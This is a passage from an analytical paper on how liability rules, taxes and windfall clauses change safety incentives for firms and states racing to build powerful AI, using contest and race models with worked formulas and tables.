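B's payoff from staying is −1.4, so it would leave if leaving ended its liability. A would then win with almost no effort, and expected harm would fall to 10. But if the law also charged firms that had left, B would expect to pay 10 for harm from A's system, which is worse than −1.4, so it would stay. The rule that does most to drive out the careless firm therefore works only if leaving ends that firm's liability.

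Under own-harm liability, if a losing system did as much damage as a winning one, A would expect to pay 10 and B 40 whoever won. Their odds would therefore stay even, and total effort would stay at 50. But B's payoff would be −15, so B would leave the race unless it remained liable after leaving, and the rule favors A, the safer firm, only through B's exit.

Winner-only liability is the only rule in the table that leaves A better off than no liability would. A pays damages when it wins, but it gains more than that because its rival spends less, so its payoff rises from 25 to 32.4. A careful developer could therefore support such a law out of self-interest, at least if its precautions cost less than 7.4.

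The same figures suggest that liability can lead one of two equal firms to be careful and the other careless, so it can create the difference between A and B as well as reward it. Suppose each firm first decides whether to take care, where the other can see its choice, and then chooses its effort. If both are careless, each has a payoff of 15 under winner-only liability. A firm that becomes careful raises its payoff by 17.4, before paying for the precautions. Its rival then gains only 12.9 by following, because it would win less often against a careful firm than the first firm did against a careless one. If the precautions cost 15, one firm takes them and the other doesn't.

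### More rivals and stronger ones

Winner-only liability can drive a careless firm out of a Tullock contest with three or more firms, but in a two-firm contest the careless firm always stays in as long as winning is still worth something to it. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, derive the equilibrium for any number of rivals that value the prize differently. For equally able firms, their formula implies that a firm stays out if winning is worth no more to it than what its rivals would spend in total without it.

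Suppose a second careful firm joins A and B. Without liability, each of the three has a one-in-three chance of winning. Under winner-only liability, B's chance falls to one in seven and expected harm falls from 20 to 14.3. B's chance falls by more than in the two-firm race, where liability cut it from a half to two fifths. If damages rise by another 43 percent, winning is worth about 86 to each careful firm and 43 to B. Without B, the two careful firms would together spend 43, as much as winning is worth to B, so B drops out. Whether leaving ends a firm's exposure doesn't matter here, because a loser owes nothing under this rule.

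However, a careless firm can remain the favorite if it is more skilled. Díaz-García and colleagues also let firms differ in what a unit of effort costs them, and in their formula the chances of winning depend on each firm's ratio of that cost to the value of winning. If B, the careless firm, gets twice as much as A from each unit of spending, it wins two races in three without liability. Winner-only liability in the two-firm example reduces B's chance to 57 percent. B's expected damages would have to exceed 55, rather than the 40 in the example, before A became more likely to win.

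Selection also depends on B knowing that it is careless. If B thought its system was as safe as A's, it would expect to pay only 10 and would race as if winning were worth 90. Both firms would spend 22.5 and have even odds again, though B would still face the full bill of 40 if it won. Jensen and colleagues study a similar mistake by giving developers different beliefs about how hard safety is to achieve. They compare helping the developer that thinks safety is harder with helping the other. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more worried developer is better if their beliefs differ greatly, but it can make the outcome less safe if the difference is small.

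### When a closer race is more dangerous

In the models so far, taking care costs developers money but doesn't slow them down. Jensen and colleagues also apply their model, in which safety and performance compete for computing power, to unequal developers. In one version, every developer can cause a disaster, and in the other, only the winner can. They couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they had a computer adjust each developer's choices to its rival's until neither wanted to change. They tested their claims at many settings, so the results are robust observations about the model but not proofs.

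In one set of tests, one developer is twice as productive as the other at turning computing power into performance. Jensen and colleagues let either the stronger or the weaker developer buy computing power at half price, as a government or cloud provider might. Helping the weaker one narrows the gap between them. Whether this makes them safer depends mainly on θ, the degree to which better performance undermines safety.

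When θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety, because each gain in performance makes safety harder to achieve. A closer race puts more pressure on the leader, which sacrifices safety to stay ahead. Helping the stronger developer is safer, since a comfortable lead lets it move computing power from performance to safety. At very high values of θ, though, helping neither is safest, because cheap computing power raises performance more than safety.

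When θ is low, the two goals conflict little and both developers are willing to invest in safety. The danger then comes from the weaker developer. Helping the leader widens the gap and forces the weaker developer to cut corners. Helping the weaker developer narrows the gap, and neither gives up much safety.

Helping the weaker developer is the safer choice much less often if only the winner can cause a disaster, since a desperate loser then does no harm. Helping the stronger developer is safer whenever θ is above −1, and helping the weaker one is safer only when θ is below −1, meaning that a 1 percent improvement in performance raises the odds of a safe outcome by more than 1 percent.

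As one developer's computing power gets cheaper, safety at first falls unless θ is low. But if the price falls far enough, rivals can barely compete, and the favored developer can be almost perfectly safe. This result assumes that the reward for winning is fixed. A developer that also valued better performance for its own sake might keep spending on it after its rivals had fallen behind.

### Charging the leader

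The subsidy results also apply to surcharges. If both developers pay half price for computing power and the price then doubles for one of them, the result is the same as subsidizing only the other. So wherever Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the leader is safer than subsidizing its rival, charging the leader more is more dangerous than charging its rival more. A surcharge on the leader narrows the gap between the two developers in the very conditions where a narrower gap makes them skimp on safety.

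The leader can reduce damages, but not a surcharge, by being careful. Winner-only liability also handicaps the leader less than it may seem. Suppose firm A gets twice as much as firm B from each unit of effort and the two are equally safe. The charge reduces the value of winning by the same proportion for both firms, so A still wins two thirds of the time, even though it expects to pay two thirds of the damages.

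If the firms choose their safety, liability can even widen the stronger firm's lead. With the same values as in the symmetric contest (a prize of 100, damages of 40 and safety costs of 40s²/2), each firm's safety equals its chance of winning, because the firm more likely to win has more reason to pay for precautions. The stronger firm's extra care reduces the damages it expects to pay if it wins. Winning is therefore worth more to it, so it also races harder than its rival. Its chance of winning rises from 67 to 71 percent. The chance that the winner's system causes harm is 41 percent, compared with 50 percent when the firms are equally able.

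Making only the stronger firm liable, for example by exempting smaller developers, leads to a worse outcome than charging whichever firm wins. The stronger firm's chance of winning falls to 63 percent, the exempt firm takes no care, and the chance of harm rises to 60 percent. Harm is still less likely than with no liability, when neither firm has a reason to be careful, but the reduction is a third smaller than when whichever firm wins is liable.

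Unequal ability to pay could produce a similar exemption without any legislator intending it. In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues consider a case where one developer loses twice as much as the other in a disaster. Under many settings, helping the developer with less to lose is safer. Helping the one with more to lose pushes its rival to give up safety to keep up, and the developer being helped can't always make up for this with extra care. Helping the one with less to lose relieves that pressure, and its rival gives up less safety to compete because it has more to lose. A poorly funded developer that could never pay a large damages award also has less to lose, so such an award would put most of the pressure to be careful on its richer rival.

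A lead doesn't guarantee caution either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* constructs an equilibrium to show how firms might restrain themselves. In it, a leader may pause while its rival catches up, but a wider lead never makes a leader pause if it would otherwise have raced. A firm that pauses gives up the profits that come from being ahead, and those profits are larger when its lead is longer.

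In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people playing an AI race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. If firms behave similarly, a charge that moves a careful leader into second place may make that firm less careful, even as it relieves the pressure on the rival that overtook it.

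## Racing to the precipice with liability added

In the contests above, firms can buy a better chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal version 2016) models a race in which teams spend no money and can improve their odds only by taking less care. Many later models of AI races build on it, including the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The Armstrong model has no courts or damages, so, as with Tullock's contest, the liability results below are derived from its payoffs unless a paper is named.

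### The original race

Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team's capability (c) is random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety (s), from 0 to 1. Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety slows the team by one unit. The team with the highest score wins.

The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. After a disaster, everyone gets 0. Only the winner can cause a disaster, because a team whose careless system goes wrong first is by definition the winner.

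The e in these payoffs is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave such teams out.

The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 5, the gap in ability between two teams is usually larger than anything the weaker one could gain by dropping its precautions. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes every precaution.

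Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI research resembled this case when they wrote, since organizations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Beating an equally safe rival, instead of losing to it, is worth s − (1 − e)s = es. Against this gain, the team must set the extra risk of destroying a prize it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting safety where es/μ = 1/n, so

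s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 0.5, safety is 0.25. Three races in four end in disaster, and each team has an expected payoff of 0.125.

If every team knows every capability, only the top two matter. Call the leader's margin in capability Δ. The runner-up can overtake by setting its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then expect s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e)s from losing. The leader takes as much care as it can without making that move worthwhile, so

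s = Δ/e,

again up to 1. A leader with a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety of 0.2. It always wins, but a narrow lead leaves it little room for caution.

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. Its safety is then c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. More capable teams therefore take more care, since they are likely to win anyway. The danger comes from races in which every team is weak.

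Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. In the two-team example, the winner's average safety is then 0.25, compared with 0.17 whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's. At an enmity of 0.5, it is 0.5 if no capability is known, 0.22 if each team knows only its own and 0.33 if teams know everyone's. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model reproduces Δ/e when luck plays no part, qualify this ranking. They find that once luck matters enough, teams are safer knowing each other's capabilities than only their own, because teams that are far apart in capability compete less.

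### Damages on top of a lost prize

Now let a court charge the winner damages of L after a disaster, measured as a multiple of the prize. The winner gets −L instead of 0, and the losers still get 0. This affects a team's decision in two ways. An extra unit of risk costs a winner 1 + L instead of 1, because it loses the prize and also pays the damages. Winning also becomes less attractive, since only a winner can receive the bill. The value of beating an equally safe rival is now es − (1 − s)L, and teams stop cutting safety where

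[es − (1 − s)L]/μ = (1 + L)/n.

Solving for safety gives the result for winner-only liability:

s = [nL + μ(1 + L)] / [n(e + L)].

Under shared liability for the full amount, a loser also gets −L after a disaster, so losing no longer avoids the bill. The value of beating an equally safe rival goes back to es, and only the higher cost of risk remains:

s = μ(1 + L)/(en).

If the teams split a single L, each pays L/n, so L/n replaces L in the second formula. Own-harm liability is the same as winner-only liability here, because losing teams never deploy anything. All these formulas have a maximum of 1.

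The table applies the rules to two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ at 0.5. Payoffs are per team.

| Damages (L) | Winner-only: safety | Winner-only: payoff | Shared in full: safety | Shared in full: payoff | Split equally: safety | Split equally: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.375 | 0.75 | −0.125 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
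| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 | −0.25 |

Damages equal to the prize cut the chance of disaster from 75 percent to 25 percent if only the winner pays, but only to 50 percent if both teams pay in full. Winner-only liability does more because it sets a minimum safety level of L/(e + L), where L is damages as a multiple of the prize and e is enmity. Below that level, a team would rather lose to an equally safe rival than win. When L and e are both 1, the minimum is 0.5, where the winner's expected damages equal its expected prize. The teams then add the 0.25 of safety that they chose without liability. Further damages raise the minimum more slowly, to 0.67 at L = 2 and 0.75 at L = 3. Shared liability sets no minimum, and each unit of damages adds 0.25 to safety.

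Both rules nevertheless reach full safety at the same critical level of damages,

L = en/μ − 1.

The rules differ only in what a loser pays after a disaster. When every team is fully safe, there are no disasters, so losers pay nothing under either rule. A team considering a first small cut in safety therefore faces the same tradeoff under both. For each unit of safety it gave up, it would gain e/μ and lose (1 + L)/n.

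In the example, the critical level is 3, or three times the prize. With five teams, it would be 9. Halving enmity or doubling μ would lower the two-team figure to 1. If the two teams split one L, the critical level would double to 6, because each team would pay only half.

### Why the teams can gain from paying damages

Under winner-only liability with L = 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, twice what it is without liability. A team that cuts safety takes some of its rival's chance of winning. If the rival does the same, their chances are equal again, but both face a higher risk of losing everything. Damages discourage these cuts, raising safety from 0.25 to 0.75. Each team's expected share of the prize therefore rises from 0.125 to 0.375, a gain of 0.25 that exceeds the 0.125 it expects to pay in damages.

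With an enmity of 1, each team's payoff under winner-only liability is μ(1 + L)/n², which rises with damages until the teams are fully safe. At lower enmity, the benefit is larger because teams also gain from a rival's safe victory. Teams in this race would therefore support winner-only liability, even before anyone knew who was ahead. In the symmetric Tullock contest, by contrast, winner-only liability cut each firm's payoff from 25 to 15, because harm didn't destroy the prize and the firms had no shared disaster to avoid.

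Shared liability for the full amount makes both teams worse off at L = 1. They face a higher risk of disaster than under winner-only liability, and both pay whenever a disaster occurs. Together they expect to pay 1 in damages, compared with 0.25 if only the winner pays. Shared liability leaves them better off than no liability only if damages exceed 2.5, when disasters become rare enough to offset the larger payments. A legislature that began with modest damages and planned to raise them later would meet more resistance to shared liability than to winner-only liability.

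A tax on a successful winner wouldn't change safety in this example, because the tax reduces the gain from winning and the loss from disaster by the same proportion when enmity is 1.

### Damages when the teams know who is ahead

When everyone knows the capabilities, damages work by making it less worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake. Under winner-only liability, a runner-up that wins at a safety of s − Δ expects (s − Δ)(1 + L) − L. Setting this equal to what it gets by losing, (1 − e)s, gives the leader's safety:

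s = [L + Δ(1 + L)]/(e + L).

If both owe the full L, losing also exposes the runner-up to damages when the leader's system fails, and the result is

s = Δ(1 + L)/e.

With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, damages of 1 raise safety from 0.2 to 0.7 if only the winner is liable, and to 0.4 if both teams owe the full amount. Under winner-only liability, the leader can choose a safety of 0.7 because it knows that its rival could win only by dropping below 0.5, where the rival's expected damages would exceed its expected prize. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the runner-up's stays at zero. Under shared liability, the leader's expected payoff is −0.2 and the runner-up's is −0.6.

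Full safety again requires the same damages under both rules, this time e/Δ − 1 times the prize. That is four times the prize for a margin of 0.2 and 99 times for a margin of 0.01, so no single level of damages guarantees safety in every race. The next table shows the winner's average safety across all possible capabilities, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 0.5 as before.

| What each team knows | No liability | Winner-only, L = 1 | Shared in full, L = 1 | Winner-only, L = 3 | Shared in full, L = 3 |
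|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its own | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Everyone's | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Damages of three times the prize prevent every disaster under both winner-only and shared liability when the teams know nothing. When they know everything, disasters still occur in 10 percent of races under winner-only liability and 42 percent under shared liability, so the two rules differ more when teams have better information about their rivals.

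Shared liability is weakest when teams know only their own capability. A very weak team almost never wins, so its own carelessness almost never adds to the damages it owes, and it must pay for a rival's disaster even when it loses. It therefore takes almost no care. Slightly stronger teams must then cut safety to stay ahead of it, and so must the teams above them. With two teams and an enmity of 1, safety under this rule is (1 + L)c/(2 + L), which is always less than the team's capability, c. However high the damages, the winner's average safety in the example can't exceed one third. Under winner-only liability, safety is L/(1 + L) + c/2, up to 1, so even the weakest team stays at or above the floor of L/(1 + L).

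The extreme damages required in close races depend on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, which matters less as decisiveness (m) rises. Luck makes a small cut in safety less valuable, so smaller damages can deter it. If two rivals know they are exactly level, adding liability to their formula implies that full safety requires damages of at least em/2 − 1, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 1, this is 4 at a decisiveness of 10, which they treat as high, and 1.5 at a decisiveness of 5, which they treat as moderate.

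Emery-Xu and colleagues also vary how bad a disaster is for the states in their model, and prove that expected safety never falls as the average harm rises, whatever the states know about each other. A state suffers this harm whoever wins, so the result is closer to shared liability than to winner-only liability. It supports the direction of the effect found here, though not its size.

Enmity also affects whether a trailing competitor uses a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of races between states, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use such a technology unless it catches up with the leader. Similarly, lower enmity reduces the damages required for full safety in the race above, because a runner-up that loses less from a rival's victory has less reason to sacrifice safety to overtake it.

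### A choice between racing and pausing

Teams in the original model can adjust their safety by any amount, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), states can only pause or race. Racing lowers a state's safety from full to 0.85, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, but improves its odds against a rival that pauses. They also allow the harm from losing control of an AI to exceed the value of winning, which Armstrong and colleagues don't.

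Both states bear this loss, whichever of them builds the dangerous system. It affects their payoffs exactly as shared liability for the full amount would, although nobody pays it to victims. The payoff formulas can therefore show how damages would work when rivals face an all-or-nothing choice.

In a race between two equally capable states, where the winner gets everything and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation), neither state would break a mutual pause if the loss from a disaster were more than about 1.6 times the value of winning. But a state facing a rival that races would pause only if the loss were more than 8.9 times that value. Between these figures, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Trust", because the outcome depends on whether each state believes the other will pause.

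If only the winner paid, the first threshold would stay at 1.6, because a state that breaks a mutual pause is the only one that can cause a disaster, and it would pay for that disaster under either rule. The second threshold would fall from 8.9 to 3.2, because a state that pauses while its rival races would no longer pay for the rival's disaster. At damages of 4, for example, each state would pause whatever the other did. With the shared cost, each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too.

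As in the original model, the two rules preserve full safety equally well once rivals have reached it, but winner-only liability gives a competitor more reason to be careful when others are not.

### If teams could spend money or leave

Teams in the original race can't spend money to improve their capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend a similar assumption for states, arguing that such races are usually too short for military budgets to grow much. The assumption is harder to defend for companies. Jensen and colleagues object that AI developers have to pay for skilled people and computing power to get performance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue.

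Adding this kind of spending would reverse a result from the Tullock contest. There, the winner had an even chance of owing damages of 40, and this expected bill of 20 reduced the value of winning from 100 to 80, so firms spent less. Here, if no team knows any capability, damages of 1 raise the value of beating an equally safe rival from 0.25 to 0.5. Liability raises the winner's chance of keeping its prize from one in four to three in four, with a one-in-four chance of paying damages. A small improvement in capability is therefore worth twice as much.

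The same is true under shared liability for the full amount. The loser has to pay under this rule, but the gap between winning and losing is also 0.5. A team that could hire more researchers would therefore have more reason to do so under either rule. Liability would make the race both safer and more expensive, and it might bring powerful AI sooner.

Higher payoffs could also attract competitors. Suppose that entering the race costs 0.1 and that a team that stays out gets nothing. Without liability, two teams enter, because a third would reduce each team's payoff to 0.06 before the entry cost. Under winner-only liability with L = 1, three teams can each expect 0.11, so a third enters. Safety is then 0.67, which is lower than the 0.75 that two teams would choose but still far above the 0.25 without liability.

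Shared liability for the full amount does the opposite. At damages between about 0.22 and 2.28, each of two teams has a negative payoff, so it would do better by leaving. If one left, the other would be certain to win and have no reason to cut safety, so it would choose a safety level of 1. The team that left would owe nothing, even if it were still liable, because there would be no disaster.

Shared liability might produce full safety at L = 1 by reducing the race to one team, while winner-only liability leaves two teams racing at a safety of 0.75. But each team would rather be the one that stays, since that team gets the whole prize. If both wait for the other to leave, they remain in the race at a safety of 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues list as future work a model in which states choose how much to spend and may stay out of the race.

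### If the winner keeps its prize after doing harm

In the original model, a disaster destroys the prize, so teams have some reason to be careful even without liability. But many real accidents injure outsiders and leave the company that caused them in business.

Suppose the winner keeps its prize of 1 whether or not its system does harm, and the losers still get 1 − e. Without liability, safety no longer affects any team's payoff except by lowering its score, so every team sets it to zero. Under winner-only liability, when no team knows any capability, the balance between speed and risk now gives

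s = 1 − e/L + μ/n,

within the limits of 0 and 1. In the two-team example, damages of 1 produce a safety of 0.25, the same as the original model without liability. Damages of 2 produce 0.75, and full safety takes 4 instead of 3. With an enmity of 1, losing the prize has the same effect on safety as paying damages equal to it, so a court has to supply the incentive that the disaster supplied before.

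Shared liability for the full amount has no effect on safety in this version until damages reach 4, when safety jumps from 0 to 1. If two teams are equally safe, winning is worth e more than losing at any level of safety, because the winner keeps the prize and both owe the same bill. The cost of a further cut in safety is also constant, at L/n, so a team gains either from every cut or from none. Winner-only liability avoids this jump because each cut in safety makes winning less attractive, which eventually stops further cuts.

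The choice of rule therefore matters more for harms a company can survive. In this example, with damages of 2, winner-only liability prevents three quarters of the accidents, while shared liability prevents none.

### Whether anyone can collect, and from what

Damages deter a team only if it expects someone to collect them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes the disaster in the original model as existential, which would leave no courts, victims or defendants. L in the formulas is then zero, however large an award the law allows. But the paper also notes that the payoffs fit a disaster that society survives, such as severe damage to critical infrastructure. It suggests that a complete ban on the technology might follow, leaving every firm with nothing from the race. Adding damages to the model makes most sense in that case, because victims could still sue.

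If teams can't tell in advance which kind of disaster they might cause, the damages for disasters after which a court can still collect have to deter both kinds. If a court could collect after half of all disasters, a team would expect to pay only half the stated damages. Damages would then have to be six times the prize, instead of three, to reach full safety in the two-team example.

The winner must also have enough money to pay the damages. A disaster destroys its prize, so the damages must come from its other assets. As *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes, solvency limits liability in practice. Trout judged, on mid-2025 figures, that a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI startups but not the largest technology companies. A liability of three times the value of winning the race could be far larger.

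A limit on assets weakens both rules, but winner-only liability still raises safety. If each team in the example could pay at most half the value of the prize, any larger award would have the same effect as L = 0.5. Safety would be 0.58 under winner-only liability and 0.375 under shared liability for the full amount, compared with 0.25 without liability. The first units of damages raise the minimum level of safety the most, so a rule that charges only the winner makes better use of limited assets.

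Teams may also differ in how much they can pay. Suppose damages equal the prize, only the winner is liable, and one of the two teams has nothing to lose but the prize. The team that can pay chooses a safety of 0.68, while the other chooses 0.53 and wins three races in four. The winner's average safety is 0.57, compared with 0.75 if both could pay.

The team that can't pay still takes more than twice as much care as it would without liability. Because its rival is less willing to cut safety to win, it can stay ahead without cutting its own safety as much. The team that can pay would choose a safety level of 0.75 against a rival that could also pay, but it chooses a lower level to compete with one that can't. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same response in states. A democracy that wants to avoid disaster takes less care when its rival is an autocracy that minds disaster less, rather than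 another democracy.

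## The windfall clause: taxing the prize instead of the harm

A winner that has caused a disaster may be unable to pay damages, whereas a windfall clause takes money only from a winner whose system works. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits that reach an unprecedented size. The main aim was to share the wealth from AI with people who might lose their jobs and otherwise gain nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines whether the same promise would also make the race safer.

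### What a firm would owe

A firm's obligation depends on its annual profits as a share of world output. In O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative version, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output. It owes 1 percent of profits between that level and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything higher. A firm with $5 trillion in profits in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

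Because the rates rise in steps and never exceed 50 percent, a firm that earns more always keeps more. The small payments in the second bracket would get a firm used to paying, and could help show in court that it meant to be bound by the clause.

The promise costs a firm little while a windfall is still unlikely. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) consider a firm with a 1 percent chance of owing that $488 billion every year from 2060. They put the present value of the expected cost at about $650 million, although their 10 percent discount rate implies closer to $1 billion. Either figure is small for a firm that could win such a prize.

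### How a pledge changes the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to the precipice model, in which firms improve their odds of winning by taking less care. The winner donates a share τ of its prize. All firms consider the donation d times as bad as a disaster, where d, which the paper calls "donation enmity", ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, firms value a donated dollar as much as one they win themselves, and at 1 they place no value on it.

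A winner whose system works now gets 1 − τd, because it keeps 1 − τ and values the donated part at τ(1 − d). A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from the part that the winner keeps, where e is enmity, plus the same τ(1 − d) from the donation. After a disaster, everyone still gets 0. The pledge therefore brings the winner's and losers's payoffs closer together, and its effect on safety is the same as multiplying enmity by

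(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

When firms know who is ahead, the leader's safety without a clause is Δ/e, where Δ is its margin in capability. With a clause it is

s = Δ(1 − τd) / [e(1 − τ)],

up to a maximum of 1. Take an enmity of 1, a margin of 0.2 and a pledge of half the prize. If d is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and safety rises from 0.2 to 0.36. If d is 1, effective enmity and safety stay where they were. The next table applies the formula to other pledges.

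| Share of the prize pledged | Safety if d = 0.2 | Safety if d = 0.5 | Safety if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 percent | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 50 percent | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 80 percent | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Most of the improvement in safety comes from very large pledges. The $5 trillion firm would give away about 10 percent of its profits, which would barely change safety in this race. Even a firm that earned all of world output would owe only 47 percent under those brackets. To make the race safe, a clause would have to take a much larger share of profits than this one, which was designed to share the proceeds.

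### Where the money goes

The last column of the table shows a tax whose proceeds no firm in the race values. If the tax takes half the prize, the winner's payoff falls by half, and so do the losers' payoffs, because the model assumes they benefit only from the part of the prize the winner keeps. Disaster is still worth 0. Every payoff has shrunk in proportion, so a runner-up deciding whether to cut safety and overtake makes the same choice as before.

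The clause works by making losing less bad. In the example with a d of 0.2, the runner-up expects nothing without a clause and 0.14 with one, so it has less reason to take a risk to win. Money that only the winner cares about doesn't help, because it doesn't make losing any better.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the winning firm's managers, who would have more wealth and power than under ordinary corporate governance. The model gives some support to this worry if the winner and losers can value the donation differently, which the original paper doesn't allow. Suppose enmity is 0.8, the margin is 0.2 and the pledge is half the prize. If the winner chooses the causes and values them as highly as its own profits, while the losers get nothing from them, safety falls from 0.25 to 0.22. This is because the winner loses nothing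 by donating, while the losers miss out on what they would have gained if it had kept the profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues want safeguards against narrow or self-interested spending, such as legal duties on the people who distribute the money and outside review of their decisions. But they also suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. The model is a reason to give this influence to all the signatories jointly, since it is the losers' opinion of the donation that discourages overtaking.

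O'Keefe and colleagues consider government taxes more democratically legitimate than private donations and perhaps harder to avoid, but they note that a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. A foreign rival might then see little benefit from losing to a taxed winner. Money from a windfall clause could be spent internationally, and the clause needs only the firms' consent.

### A tax that only the winner feels

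A loser's benefit from a rival's success may not depend on how much profit the rival keeps. Better medicines and cheaper services, for example, would be worth just as much to the loser if a government taxed the winner. The following case therefore assumes that a tax at rate t reduces only the winner's payoff. It is derived from the model's payoffs and doesn't appear in the paper.

If the system works, the winner gets 1 − t and each loser still gets 1 − e. A runner-up that overtakes at a safety of s − Δ therefore expects (s − Δ)(1 − t), compared with (1 − e)s from losing. Setting these equal, as before, gives the leader's safety:

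s = Δ(1 − t)/(e − t),

up to 1, for any t below e. With an enmity of 0.8 and a margin of 0.2, a tax of 40 percent raises safety from 0.25 to 0.3. A windfall clause has exactly this effect when firms value the donation as much as a rival's victory (d = e), in which case a pledge of τ is equivalent to a tax of τe.

At an enmity of 1, the formula gives s = Δ at any tax rate. A loser then gets nothing, so the runner-up will overtake whenever winning is worth more than nothing. A tax on success can reduce the value of winning but can't make it negative. Damages can make it negative, because a winner that causes a disaster ends up owing money.

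The next table compares the tax with winner-only liability at an enmity of 0.8. Damages are a multiple of the prize, and the expected payment is the leader's.

| Charge on the winner | Safety | Expected payment | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Tax of 40 percent | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Damages of 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

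The leader pays about the same under either charge, but damages raise safety almost four times as much. Damages also leave the leader better off than no charge would, while the tax leaves it worse off. The difference comes from when the winner pays. Without a charge, a winner gains 1 by avoiding a disaster. The tax reduces that gain to 0.6 because it applies only if the system works, while damages raise it to 1.2 because they apply only if the system fails.

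Liability reduces the expected value of winning, as a tax does, but the winner can lower its liability bill by taking more care. Calling liability a prize tax hides this, its main effect in this model. The difference matters even more when a company can survive the harm it causes and keep its prize. In that case, if no firm knows who is ahead, a tax below the level of enmity leaves safety at zero, because the winner owes the same amount whether or not its system hurts anyone.

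A smaller prize could still slow a race in which firms spend money to go faster. In Gan's baseline calibration, most of the pressure to race comes from the contest for the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats liability and prize-sharing as complements because liability makes unsafe deployment more costly, while prize-sharing makes being first less important.

### When firms would sign

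A firm that signed alone could be at a disadvantage, because investors might prefer rivals that keep all their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donation in shares to reduce this problem. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* instead uses an assurance contract, under which the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. A firm then only needs to compare a race in which everyone has signed with one in which no one has.

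The paper first considers an early clause, which firms sign before they know who will lead. Only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees full safety, since the leader's margin might be tiny. Firms accept such a pledge if d is at most 1 minus the payoff they would expect without a clause. In the paper's standard example, with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, this limit is about 0.4. Without a clause, 23 percent of those races end in disaster.

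Firms are more willing to sign a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous. A firm can consider the donation worse and still sign when there are more firms, when enmity is higher or when capabilities are closer together. With two firms, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, each firm's expected payoff without a clause is only 0.08, so it would sign even if it considered the donation 92 percent as bad as a disaster.

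These gains depend on firms caring about the donation, since a winner that pledges its whole prize keeps none of it. A firm interested only in its own profits has a d of 1 and would never sign. The paper's claim that the agreement is in firms' interests is therefore true only if those interests include the causes that receive the money.

Firms could also sign a late clause, after learning everyone's capabilities. The losers always agree if the leader does, so the leader's view decides. A clause that guarantees full safety benefits the leader if

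d ≤ 1/(1 + s),

where s is the leader's safety without a clause. This limit is never below 0.5, and the firms no longer have to pledge everything. The leader's favorite pledge is the smallest one that makes it fully safe. With an enmity of 1, a margin of 0.2 and a d of 0.2, that is 83 percent of the prize. The leader then values its expected outcome at 0.83 instead of 0.2, although it keeps only 0.17 of the prize for itself.

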